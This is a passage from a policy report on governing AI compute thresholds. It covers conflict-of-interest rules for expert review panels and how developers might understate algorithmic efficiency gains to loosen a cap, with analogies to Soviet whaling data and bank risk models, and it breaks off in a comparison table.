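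Jean-Noël Barrot, then digital minister, denied the allegations and said the ethics authority was there to prevent conflicts of interest. O had argued publicly, including in an open letter from European executives in June 2023, that the Act would harm Europe's competitiveness. The authority confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on O, which is not a finding of wrongdoing.

The French government wanted a French AI champion and had its own reasons to seek lighter rules, so the case doesn't show that O changed its policy. But it illustrates how hard it is to design a cooling-off period, during which a person who has left office may not take certain jobs or lobby former colleagues. A three-year ban from May 2022 was long enough to cover all the final negotiations, but a ban on lobbying may not stop a former minister from privately advising a company while others meet the officials.

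Wei and colleagues were told that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Its size and its partnership with OpenAI could also explain why it had two.

People have moved in both directions between frontier developers and the government institutes that test their models. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, after giving up his seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. VentureBeat had reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency opposed the appointment, mainly because of his links to the effective altruism movement. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the institute needed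 the country's top talent.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. The institute had agreed in 2024 to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. No evidence has emerged that the prospect of a job affected its work, and it had no power to regulate either company. In Britain, Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind to lead research at the government's AI institute, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. Both could bring knowledge that the civil service lacked.

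A more recent appointment shows that a government can get advice from industry without an expert panel. In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as an adviser on the use of AI in industry. Haeck (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, reported that Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules weeks earlier. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, objected that a company that had fought the rules would now help decide how Europe adopted AI.

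Snabe's job is to increase the use of AI, which gives the Commission a reason to choose someone from industry. He does not set the compute threshold, but he advises Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. By November he was presenting his plans to the board of member states that oversees the AI Act, according to Uuk.

### The EU panel and the climate panel

In the EU, a separate scientific panel gives advice on the most capable AI models. The European Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their term, from being employed by an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also bars them from taking instructions from anyone.

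The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) also required applicants to complete a form covering their jobs, consultancy, advisory posts and research support over the past five years. They had to declare any current shareholding worth more than €10,000, or with at least 5 per cent of the votes, in a company with an interest in the panel's work. They also had to declare intellectual property that the panel's work might affect, and the relevant interests of a spouse, children or parents. The Commission publishes the members' declarations.

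An interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. If officials decide it creates a conflict, they can reject the applicant, or appoint them but exclude them from particular meetings, drafting or votes. The Commission must also consider conflicts when it chooses who prepares an opinion. This matters because one lead author and two contributors may write an opinion for a panel of 60.

The ban applies only to current employment. Members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. Both have since called for more outside scrutiny of AI companies, so a former job does not reliably indicate a person's current views. The regulation also does not stop members from joining a developer when their terms end.

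The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011 after an outside review criticised it for not having one. The policy covers its leaders, authors, review editors and technical staff. It defines a conflict as an interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or create an unfair advantage. A strong opinion from which the holder gains nothing counts as bias rather than a conflict, and the IPCC handles bias by putting people with different views on the same team.

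In a compute review, it would help to distinguish a known opinion, such as a scientist's public campaign for a tight cap, from a conflict of interest, such as owning a developer's shares. Excluding scientists with either would leave few people who had thought seriously about the question. The EU's form includes a question about positions applicants have defended, but these positions don't automatically exclude them.

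The IPCC is more flexible than the EU about conflicts of interest, but it discloses less of what people declare. It can accept an author with a conflict if the author offers a unique contribution and the IPCC can manage the conflict, but it must then disclose the conflict publicly. Otherwise it keeps declarations confidential.

A 2011 dispute showed the value of barring people from assessing their own work. Sven Teske of Greenpeace was a lead author of a chapter in the IPCC's report on renewable energy. The report's press release highlighted a scenario he had helped write, in which renewables supplied almost 80 per cent of the world's energy by 2050. Defenders of the report replied that the scenario came from peer-reviewed research and was one of 164 that the authors had considered. A compute review would have the same problem if it asked the researchers behind the leading estimate of algorithmic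 progress to judge which estimate was best.

Some members of the United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI come from the private sector (United Nations, *Panel Members*). In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel's first report had not settled how the panel understood, secured and demonstrated its independence. Ahmed (2026) then reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

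The EU's ban might not cover a tie like that, because a charitable foundation is not an AI provider, even if its donor owns part of one. The EU's form does ask about support from non-profit bodies, so an expert would have to declare the money, but officials would still have to notice the connection to the provider.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the least burdensome rule, and it lets everyone stay on the panel. But "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which disclosure made advice worse. Some students guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students examined the jars closely and advised them. The researchers paid some advisers more when the guesses were accurate and others more when the guesses were high, and told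 only some of the guessers about their adviser's incentive.

| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| A high guess, with the guesser unaware of this | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high guess, with the guesser aware of this | about $24 | about $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict marked the advice down by about $6 instead of $3. But their advisers had raised it by $4, so the final guesses were higher than when the conflict was secret. As a result, the guessers earned less and the advisers earned more. The researchers thought disclosure had made advisers feel freer to exaggerate, since they had given fair warning, and had also given them a reason to do so, to offset the expected markdown.

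The students were playing for small sums and had no reputations to protect. In a later experiment by Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009), disclosure did reduce bias when the people receiving the advice could penalise a biased adviser. Members of an expert panel meet repeatedly and can check one another's calculations, so crude exaggeration is less likely to succeed. After declaring an interest, they could still argue more confidently for a baseline or benchmark that favours it.

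Disclosure also works better when someone acts on the declarations. HATVP (2026) reports that the French authority received 10,362 declarations, reviewed 5,795 and referred 57 cases to the courts. It found a risk of conflict for 38.6 per cent of the officials it reviewed and made recommendations to them. It also checked 30 former senior officials' planned private-sector jobs for the risk of foreign influence. An international review body would need a similar check, because a state that wanted a looser cap could offer jobs through its companies or universities.

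### Recusal, divestment and cooling-off periods

Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision in which one has an interest, works well when there are many separate decisions. A patent examiner, for example, can pass one application to a colleague. But a compute limit is a single number that affects every developer above or near it, so an expert with shares in one developer would have to step aside from the whole estimate, which amounts to leaving the review.

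US law already requires federal officials to step aside from particular matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. The patent study suggests that this requirement applies too late, because examiners favoured firms that might later hire them. A review body could ask members to report any approach from a developer, but this would not cover members who only hope for an offer.

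Divestment removes a financial interest completely if the person sells every relevant holding. In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. Sacks's spokeswoman called the claim of a conflict false. She said that he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell, and that the job had cost him money.

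The disagreement was partly about what counts as an AI investment. A compute threshold affects fewer companies directly, so the review body could list the developers near the limit, their largest investors and their main suppliers, and require its members to sell any shares in them. Former employees might still find it hard to sell, because a private company can restrict sales of its shares. The review body would then need to keep them out of the decision or let someone else manage the shares. Letting someone else manage the shares is a weak safeguard if the former employee knows exactly what they still own.

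A cooling-off period restricts the jobs regulators can take after they leave, and some people want it to be permanent. Sheila Bair, a former head of the US agency that insures bank deposits, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they had regulated, PBS reported. Amit Seru, a researcher who studied bank regulators, replied that the revolving door was not in itself to blame for ineffective regulation. According to Chicago Booth, former SEC staff filed 789 notices over five years that they intended to represent outside companies before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving it.

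Existing bans may also fail to cover work on a threshold. US law permanently bars former officials from representing others on a matter they worked on in government if it involved specific parties, such as a contract or a patent application. A general rule normally doesn't count, so an official who had spent years setting a compute threshold could lobby on it without facing the permanent ban. To close this gap, a law on compute reviews would have to name the review as a restricted matter.

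Suppose a reviewer could earn €200,000 a year more at a developer for the next ten years, or €2 million in total. A two-year ban on joining a developer after leaving the post would reduce the gain to €1.6 million, leaving four fifths of the temptation. It would also cost an honest reviewer €400,000 in lost earnings. A government could pay reviewers during the ban for much less than a badly set cap would cost, but it would still have to persuade researchers to leave a fast-moving field for two years.

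Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not justify such bans. A ban could deter talented people from working for a regulator, and the prospect of a better job later may make regulators work harder. Retention was already getting worse among the bank regulators. According to Liberty Street Economics, about 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed for three years or more, but only 64 per cent of those who started two decades later did.

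### Keeping the experts without giving them a vote

These rules may exclude the people who know most about the subject. Zenner argues that the best AI experts often have some contact with industry, such as research grants, contracts to test models or policy work. He thinks this need not be a problem if the panel has enough members without such ties and is impartial as a group. He also warns against repeating earlier European expert groups, which were full of generalists who knew little about advanced AI. The panel's national quotas also narrow the pool of candidates, because they reserve at least 48 of its 60 seats for nationals of EU and associated countries.

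The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* criticises the plan to "actively manage" conflicts of interest. It quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety regulator, who said that a conflict "must be eliminated".

Evidence from drug regulation partly supports both positions. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). At 73 per cent of them, at least one member or voting consultant had declared a conflict, but only about 1 per cent of members stepped aside. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would have made most results less favourable to the drug but would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

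Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied more than 15,000 votes by members of FDA drug advisory committees. Members with financial ties only to the drug's manufacturer voted in its favour about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for members without ties. Members who also had ties to the manufacturer's competitors showed no such bias. An AI panel shouldn't rely on ties to competing developers to cancel out, because a looser compute cap could benefit several developers at once, and an expert who had consulted for three of them could have more reason to favour it.

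Limiting the number of members with industry ties reduces their influence but does not remove it. Suppose ten reviewers estimate how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year. The seven without ties give evenly spaced estimates from 2.4-fold to 3.6-fold, averaging 3-fold, and the three with ties all estimate 1.5-fold. The table shows the result when the body revises an initial cap of 10^24 FLOP after three years.

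| How the body combines the estimates | Annual gain | New cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seven without ties count | 3.0 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Median of all ten | 2.7 | 5.1 × 10^22 |
| Average of all ten | 2.55 | 6.0 × 10^22 |

Three biased members out of ten would raise the cap by 63 per cent if the body used the average, and by 37 per cent if it used the median. If the three could give evidence but not submit an estimate, they could change the result only by persuading at least some of the others. If they are right, a good argument should be enough to do that.

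Some bodies already hear from people with a stake in the outcome but don't let them decide it. FDA drug committees usually include an industry representative who joins the discussion but doesn't vote. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency goes further when it assesses whether a substance causes cancer. It can invite specialists with important knowledge and a conflict of interest, but they may not draft the sections that interpret the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation.

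This seems the best arrangement for a compute review if the panel knows enough to question the witnesses. A panel of generalists might accept whatever framework the developers' engineers offered, which would let the engineers shape the decision without a vote. Some members therefore need recent experience with large training runs. Former employees could provide it if they have sold their shares and accept a paid cooling-off period. The panel should also hear witnesses with opposing interests, as the model of biased advice suggests.

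In the EU, companies can join an Advisory Forum that is separate from the scientific panel. Its 174 members include industry, academia and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The panel can also hold hearings with outsiders if at least three members ask for one, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. If a company won't volunteer data, the panel's lead author on a task can ask the AI Office to demand it, with the support of a third of the members.

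The Commission has not yet used this structure for a threshold review. It says the panel includes experts in measuring compute, but its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not list the threshold among the areas of initial work that members discussed on 23 November 2026. The Commission can also reject the panel's advice, so even a fully independent panel could not stop developers from lobbying the officials who make the final decision.

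## Hiding efficiency gains to delay a tighter limit

Even a review panel with no ties to developers would need their data on efficiency gains. If the panel uses that data to lower a compute cap, a developer training close to the cap has a reason to underreport its gains. Economists call this incentive the ratchet effect. They developed the theory to explain why managers in planned economies kept output below what their factories could produce.

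### The ratchet effect in two periods

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, pointed out that planners almost everywhere base future targets partly on current performance. A manager therefore has to weigh the higher earnings from doing well this year against the harder target that follows.

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985) studies a planner who makes no promise about how targets will change. The planner pays a factory for its output but can't see whether the factory's productivity is low or high. The planner offers a payment, and the factory produces. The planner then infers the factory's productivity and offers a new payment, and the factory produces again.

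These numbers are illustrative, but the factory's costs follow the form in their worked example. The planner pays €1 million a unit and charges the factory a fixed €500,000, so a low-productivity factory makes one unit and just breaks even. A high-productivity factory makes the most profit from two units, which cost it €1 million. But producing two units reveals its productivity, so the planner doubles the fixed charge the next year and the profit disappears. If the factory makes only one unit, at a cost of €250,000, the planner assumes its productivity is low and leaves the charge unchanged.

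| What the high-productivity factory does in year 1 | Profit in year 1 | Profit in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes two units and reveals its productivity | €500,000 | €0 | €500,000 |
| Makes one unit and hides its productivity | €250,000 | €500,000 | €750,000 |

Hiding the efficiency gain costs the factory €250,000 in the first year and brings in €500,000 in the second. This is profitable if the factory values a euro in the second year at more than half a euro in the first.

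The planner in the model knows that a productive factory may hold back, so it doesn't take low output as proof of low productivity. Depending on how much they would lose by hiding their productivity, productive factories may all hide it, all reveal it, or sometimes hide it and sometimes reveal it. Freixas and colleagues also note that the planner would do at least as well by committing from the start to a rule for revising the payments. Planners rarely do this, perhaps because factories would not believe the promise, a new planner could drop it, or a plan covering every possibility would cost too much to write.

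A treaty could make such a commitment by dividing its cap by three every year, whatever developers reported, so nobody would gain by hiding progress. But if efficiency only doubled each year, after three years it would have risen 8-fold while the cap had fallen 27-fold. Developers would have 30 per cent of the effective compute the treaty meant to allow, and they would press hard to reopen the schedule.

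### A false report under a compute cap

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and a developer finds a method that makes its training three times as efficient. (These numbers are also illustrative.) The developer trains a model at the cap and gets the equivalent of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reviewers then ask how much its efficiency has improved. If it tells the truth, they lower the cap to 3.3 × 10^23, and its next model gets the equivalent of 10^24 again. If it says that efficiency has only doubled, they lower the cap to 5 × 10^23, and its next model gets the equivalent of 1.5 × 10^24.

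A factory has to produce less to hide its capacity, but this developer got the full benefit of the new method in the first year and still got a looser cap in the second. Hiding the efficiency gain would therefore benefit even a developer that cared very little about the future, unless the models it released revealed the gain.

The table shows what happens if efficiency triples every year and the developer goes on reporting that it doubles.

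| Years since baseline | True efficiency | Reported efficiency | Cap (FLOP) | Effective level of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 1.25 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^24 |

After three years, the cap has fallen 8-fold while efficiency has risen 27-fold, so the effective limit is about 3.4 times looser than intended under the treaty. The review would seem to outsiders to be working, because it has lowered the cap every year. If the false reports continued, the limit would be 7.6 times too loose after five years.

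Published research wouldn't expose the false figure. If efficiency doubles every year, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 12 months, and if efficiency triples every year, it halves every 7.6 months. Both halving times are within the 5 to 14 month interval that Ho and colleagues estimated.

The cap itself would give the developer a good excuse for reporting slower efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute may have driven much of the measured progress in algorithms. A cap would stop the largest runs from growing, so reviewers might reasonably expect efficiency to improve more slowly, and a developer that reported a slowdown might be telling the truth.

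The 3.4-fold result also assumes that the reviewers believe the report. If they think that doubling and tripling are equally likely, and that any developer would claim doubling, they might ignore the report and divide the cap by 14.7, the geometric mean of 8 and 27. The limit would then be only 1.8 times too loose if efficiency had tripled each year, but about half what it should be if efficiency had doubled. An honest developer could not easily correct this, because a dishonest one would also report doubling.

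### Why counting chips does not reveal the gain

Inspectors could know exactly how many operations a training run used without knowing how capable the resulting model is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses the available tools. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and electricity meters show roughly how hard a data centre is working. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, at least when the customer isn't trying to disguise the work. Meters built into chips could count the operations directly, but nobody has a working prototype. If a developer trained two models with 10^24 FLOP each, one using a three-year-old method and the other using this year's, all these tools could give much the same readings.

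The EU, the US under its revoked executive order, and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, without an independent technical check.

Heim and Koessler say compute thresholds are hard to get around because, for a given model design and training algorithm, training with less compute normally produces a less capable model. They treat better algorithms as gradual progress rather than an attempt to evade the threshold, which is reasonable as long as the regulator can see the progress.

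Scher and colleagues would verify their cap by tracking chips, but would need interviews and whistleblowers to verify their restrictions on research. Inspectors would also see the code for every run above 10^22 FLOP, so a developer would have to hide its method from specialists reading that code. But the restrictions could make developers less willing to volunteer information, because a developer that reported a better training algorithm might be admitting to banned research.

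### How long a method stays secret

A developer can hide an efficiency gain only as long as everyone else who has the method also keeps it secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, without publishing the details of the method. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on mathematics and coding tests, and described its training in a paper. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

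The developer in the three-year example would need to do slightly better than that. If efficiency triples every year, it rises 8-fold in about 23 months, so reviewers who believe the 8-fold figure at 36 months are about 13 months behind. The developer could produce the same result by keeping each new method secret for 13 months. A four-month delay would make the limit only about 1.4 times too loose.

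But DeepSeek faced no compute cap in 2025. Under a cap, publishing the method would have helped tighten its own limit, so it might have kept the method secret too.

One developer that honestly reports an efficient method can still defeat other developers' attempts to hide it, because efficiency is easier to understate than to fake. A developer can run a good method badly, but it can't reach a set level of performance with a tenth of the usual compute unless it has an efficient method or has cheated. Auditors can look for signs that it trained on the test questions, left some of the compute out of the total, or used a rival's model as a teacher. In 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which would make DeepSeek's methods look more efficient than they were.

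The result depends on how reviewers treat the honest developer's evidence. Suppose ten developers have the method, and nine report an 8-fold gain while one demonstrates a 27-fold gain. If the reviewers use the median, the lie succeeds completely. If they use the average, 9.9, the cap is still 2.7 times too loose. If they use the largest demonstrated gain, the cap is right, but any developer that really had achieved only an 8-fold gain would be left with 30 per cent of the intended effective compute until it caught up.

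A developer with good algorithms and few chips would have a reason to disclose its efficiency gains, but if a cap bound only a few very large companies, there might be no such developer among them. The companies with such gains could then all stay silent without agreeing to do so.

### Staff, papers and published models

Hiding an efficiency gain also requires the employees who know about it to keep quiet. Suppose 500 employees know, and each has one chance in a thousand of telling the reviewers in any year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody tells the reviewers is 61 per cent over one year and 22 per cent over three. Real employees don't act independently, because they get the same legal warnings and often own shares that would lose value if the gain were revealed.

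Employees may also be more likely to take what they know to a competitor than to a regulator. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of stealing secrets about its Grok model before taking a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month, and OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other labs' trade secrets. When a method leaks to a rival, reviewers don't learn about it unless the rival tells them, and the rival then has the same reason to keep quiet.

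Companies had become more secretive about their methods before any cap existed. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, partly by holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. If efficiency triples every year, a six-month delay would hide a gain of about 1.7-fold. Anthropic's refusal to let METR publish its assessment of its own breakthroughs fits the same pattern. The loss curves that Anthropic and OpenAI published don't show how they trained their models.

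Governments have restricted researchers' travel and model exports more than the publication of papers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might disclose confidential information. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule requiring licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but it announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. There is no evidence that any company or state adopted these restrictions to influence a threshold review. Reviewers couldn't treat a developer's silence as suspicious, because such restrictions or ordinary commercial reasons could explain it.

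Rivals and reviewers can sometimes work out an efficiency gain from the models a developer releases. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one method, in which researchers group models of about the same capability and look for those that used less compute than any earlier model in the group. The fall in compute over time gives a direct estimate of algorithmic progress. Outsiders often have to guess how much compute a model used, but under a cap inspectors would have a record of it for every large run. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matched older ones trained with 10^25, the inspectors would know that efficiency had risen about 10-fold.

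The researchers did not have enough data to tell whether progress depended on the scale of the training run, so the method could miss a gain that appeared only in very large runs. A developer could also attribute its model's improvement to fine-tuning or better tools if the review didn't count those.

To be safe, the developer would have to keep its best model off the market or make it perform badly on tests. It would then face the factory's problem again, losing sales now in return for a looser limit later. But the loss might be small if it could use the best model internally to write code and run experiments while selling a weaker one. Gains are therefore most likely to stay hidden where a developer profits from its models without releasing them. A military laboratory would have even less need to release them.

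### When boasting pays

Developers that want publicity, funding or new researchers have a strong reason to announce efficiency gains rather than hide them. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million. The company said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but the figure helped convince investors that developers might need far fewer chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025.

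A developer's public claims can also contradict what it later tells reviewers. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Dario Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was making a given level of capability about four times cheaper to train each year. He was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports and did not face a compute cap. If a company whose chief executive had said this reported that its efficiency was only doubling each year, reviewers could ask it to explain the difference. Companies can avoid the problem by keeping their public claims vague, or by boasting about their models' capabilities without mentioning how much compute they used.

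Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found that people in their experiments restricted their output substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and hardly at all when there was. One reason may be that a worker who reveals their ability can move if the employer then asks for too much. A developer could similarly move to another country under national thresholds. Under a global cap there would be only one review body, so revealing a gain would tighten the limit wherever the developer went.

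### Overstating a rival's gains

Anyone who wants a tighter limit, perhaps a state with few chips, has the opposite incentive and can exaggerate other developers' progress. Suppose efficiency triples each year but reviewers accept a rival state's claim that it quadruples. After three years, they would divide the cap by 64 instead of 27, making the effective limit 42 per cent of what the treaty intended.

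The accused developer would struggle to defend itself. It could deny having the secret method, but a developer that had it would deny it too. It could open its code and training records to inspectors, but a rival might have made the accusation to expose them. Reviewers can protect both sides by refusing to act on a claimed gain until someone demonstrates it. That rule would also protect a developer that was hiding a gain, if nobody else had the method.

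### Soviet whaling

The International Whaling Commission set limits on how many whales its members could kill and how small the whales could be. It relied on the members' own reports, and no independent observers sailed with the fleets until 1972. Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* estimates that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them, about a third, out of their reports. In the Antarctic they reported killing 2,710 humpbacks when they had killed 48,721.

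Soviet planners also used a ratchet, often setting each year's target at the previous year's catch. The theory suggests crews might have held back to keep their targets low, but the pressure to catch more was stronger. Crews earned bonuses worth 25 to 60 per cent of their salaries for meeting the target, and the industry could easily replace most of those who missed it. Instead of catching less, the fleets hid their catches from the Commission and could profit fully from them, as developers can from hidden efficiency gains under a compute cap.

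The false reports also led the Commission to loosen a limit. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales but told the Commission that they were killing mostly males. The Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males. It reduced the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt the smaller females, which the Soviet fleets had already severely depleted.

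Many people at the Commission knew that the Soviet Union was breaking the rules, though probably not on what scale. Reviewers of a compute cap could likewise be sure that a developer was hiding something but have no better number to use.

Soviet officials also had to keep their false figures consistent with one another. According to *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015), officials sometimes reported two or three small whales as one or two larger ones to make the catch match the amount of oil the fleet had produced. A developer would have similar trouble making a false efficiency figure fit its test scores, compute records and research spending.

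Soviet fleets also over-reported some catches, claiming 52,931 fin whales in the Antarctic when they had killed only 44,960. The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey has suggested that over-reporting would have made the season's shared limit seem to fill up sooner, so that other countries' fleets had to stop while the Soviet ships carried on. Ivashchenko and Clapham made a quick check of the catch data and did not find enough over-reporting to shorten a season.

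The true Soviet records later exposed false reports by Japan. In 1968 and 1969 Japanese fleets in the North Pacific reported that 97.3 per cent of the female sperm whales they killed were of legal size. Soviet internal records for the same years showed 6.6 per cent, even though Soviet crews were looking for the largest whales. In 1973, with observers on board, the Japanese fleets reported that only 14 per cent of females reached the old minimum length. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, found the same pattern in the Southern Hemisphere, where Japan reported 5,686 legal-sized females out of 5,799 and one Soviet fleet's true records showed 153 out of 5,536.

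One accurate set of records was therefore enough to discredit another country's reports, much as one honest developer could discredit nine dishonest ones. But the Soviet records stayed secret until the 1990s, and the comparisons came more than 40 years after the first catches, too late to influence the limits that the false reports had affected.

Soviet whaling is strong evidence that a state will falsify data for decades when nobody checks, but the Soviet fleets were also breaking the whaling limits. A developer hiding an efficiency gain could obey the compute cap and mislead only the review. That deception would be easier to justify to its staff and harder to prove.

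### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks provide a closer parallel, because regulators let large banks use their own models to help set their limits. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the international Basel II standard, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve each model, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

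Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared German banks' estimated default rates with the actual rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

The comparison alone can't show that the banks did this on purpose, since the period included a recession they might not have expected. But supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so at any moment a bank's estimates determined the capital it needed for some loans but not for others. The researchers could therefore take firms with both kinds of loan and compare the estimates for the same firm in the same year. Where the estimate affected the capital requirement, it was 22 to 29 per cent lower.

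The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they were understating, which suggests they knew the risk was higher than they reported. Banks that were short of capital and had more to gain understated the risk by more. A developer's private plans could similarly reveal hidden efficiency gains. If it told reviewers that its efficiency had doubled but budgeted for its next model as though it had tripled, the budget would be better evidence of its actual efficiency than the report.

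The large banks that used their own models increased their lending by about 9 per cent compared with banks that stayed on the older, simpler system. If efficiency reports worked the same way, a looser cap would mainly help the developers with enough computing power to train up to it.

For loans made in the year after the reform, the banks' estimates fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues did not find that banks had simply lowered their existing estimates when the new rules began to apply. They think the rules changed the banks' incentives, and that this made the models worse at measuring risk.

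A developer could loosen a compute limit in the same way without falsifying a number. It could leave its best method out of the tests reviewers see, or never measure the method's gain on the performance measure the review uses. Its engineers would know from their own work that training now took much less compute, but the company would have no document that contradicted its report.

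## Mandatory efficiency reports and independent replication

If nobody requires a company to measure its own progress, it can avoid having a document that contradicts what it tells reviewers. A mandatory efficiency report would create that document by requiring a developer to state how much compute its methods need to reach a set level of performance. Since developers have reasons to understate their gains, a review body would also need independent replication, in which people with no stake in the result repeat the measurement. Neither the EU nor California requires efficiency reports, so the evidence on how they would work comes from other industries, economic theory and the outside evaluators to whom AI companies have recently given access.

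### What a report would contain

The basic measurement is how much compute a training method needs to reach a fixed score on an agreed test. A developer would train models of several sizes with a baseline method, such as the standard one from 2023, and again with its new method.

| Performance level on the agreed test | Compute with the baseline method (FLOP) | Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
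|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10^21 | 6.3 × 10^20 | 1.6 |
| B | 1 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^21 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 4.0 |

The gain grows with scale here, as it did for the transformer, so reporting only level A would be accurate but misleading. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the reviewers need the gain at the level the baseline method reaches with 10^24 FLOP. If the pattern continues, the gain there is about 6.3-fold and the cap should fall to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but if the gain levels off at 4-fold, the cap should fall only to 2.5 × 10^23. The developer should therefore report every result and leave the extrapolation to the reviewers.

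Researchers already measure training efficiency by timing how long a model takes to reach a fixed target. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, volunteers train a small language model to a set test loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Their best time fell from 45 minutes to under 3 in about a year. AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses the same kind of test, but the winner of its first competition was only 28 per cent faster than the baseline. AlgoPerf contestants could change the training algorithm but not the model, while speedrunners could change almost anything. An efficiency report would need a rule on what may change, or developers would pick the narrower test.

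Two methods that each double efficiency may together give less than a fourfold gain, so developers should measure their whole current recipe as well as its parts. They should also test finished models and count the compute from every stage of training, since about half the progress that Ivanov measured in open models came after pretraining.

Developers have to be measured on the same test because their private loss scales have little in common. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, gives a loss of 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, yet the two models score only 3 points apart on Anthropic's capability index. A review body could build a shared test from text too recent for any model to have trained on, and keep it secret.

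The reports would have to cover models that a developer uses only internally. Reports on released models alone would have missed two Anthropic models. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the same index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. In August, it had an unreleased model whose loss, 0.238, almost matched Fable 5.2's.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes one treaty proposal with yearly threshold reviews and notes that Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. If efficiency triples each year, it rises by about 20 per cent in two months. Developers could file a report whenever they first use a method in a large run, so that reviewers don't start each review with last year's data.

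### What developers have to report now

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
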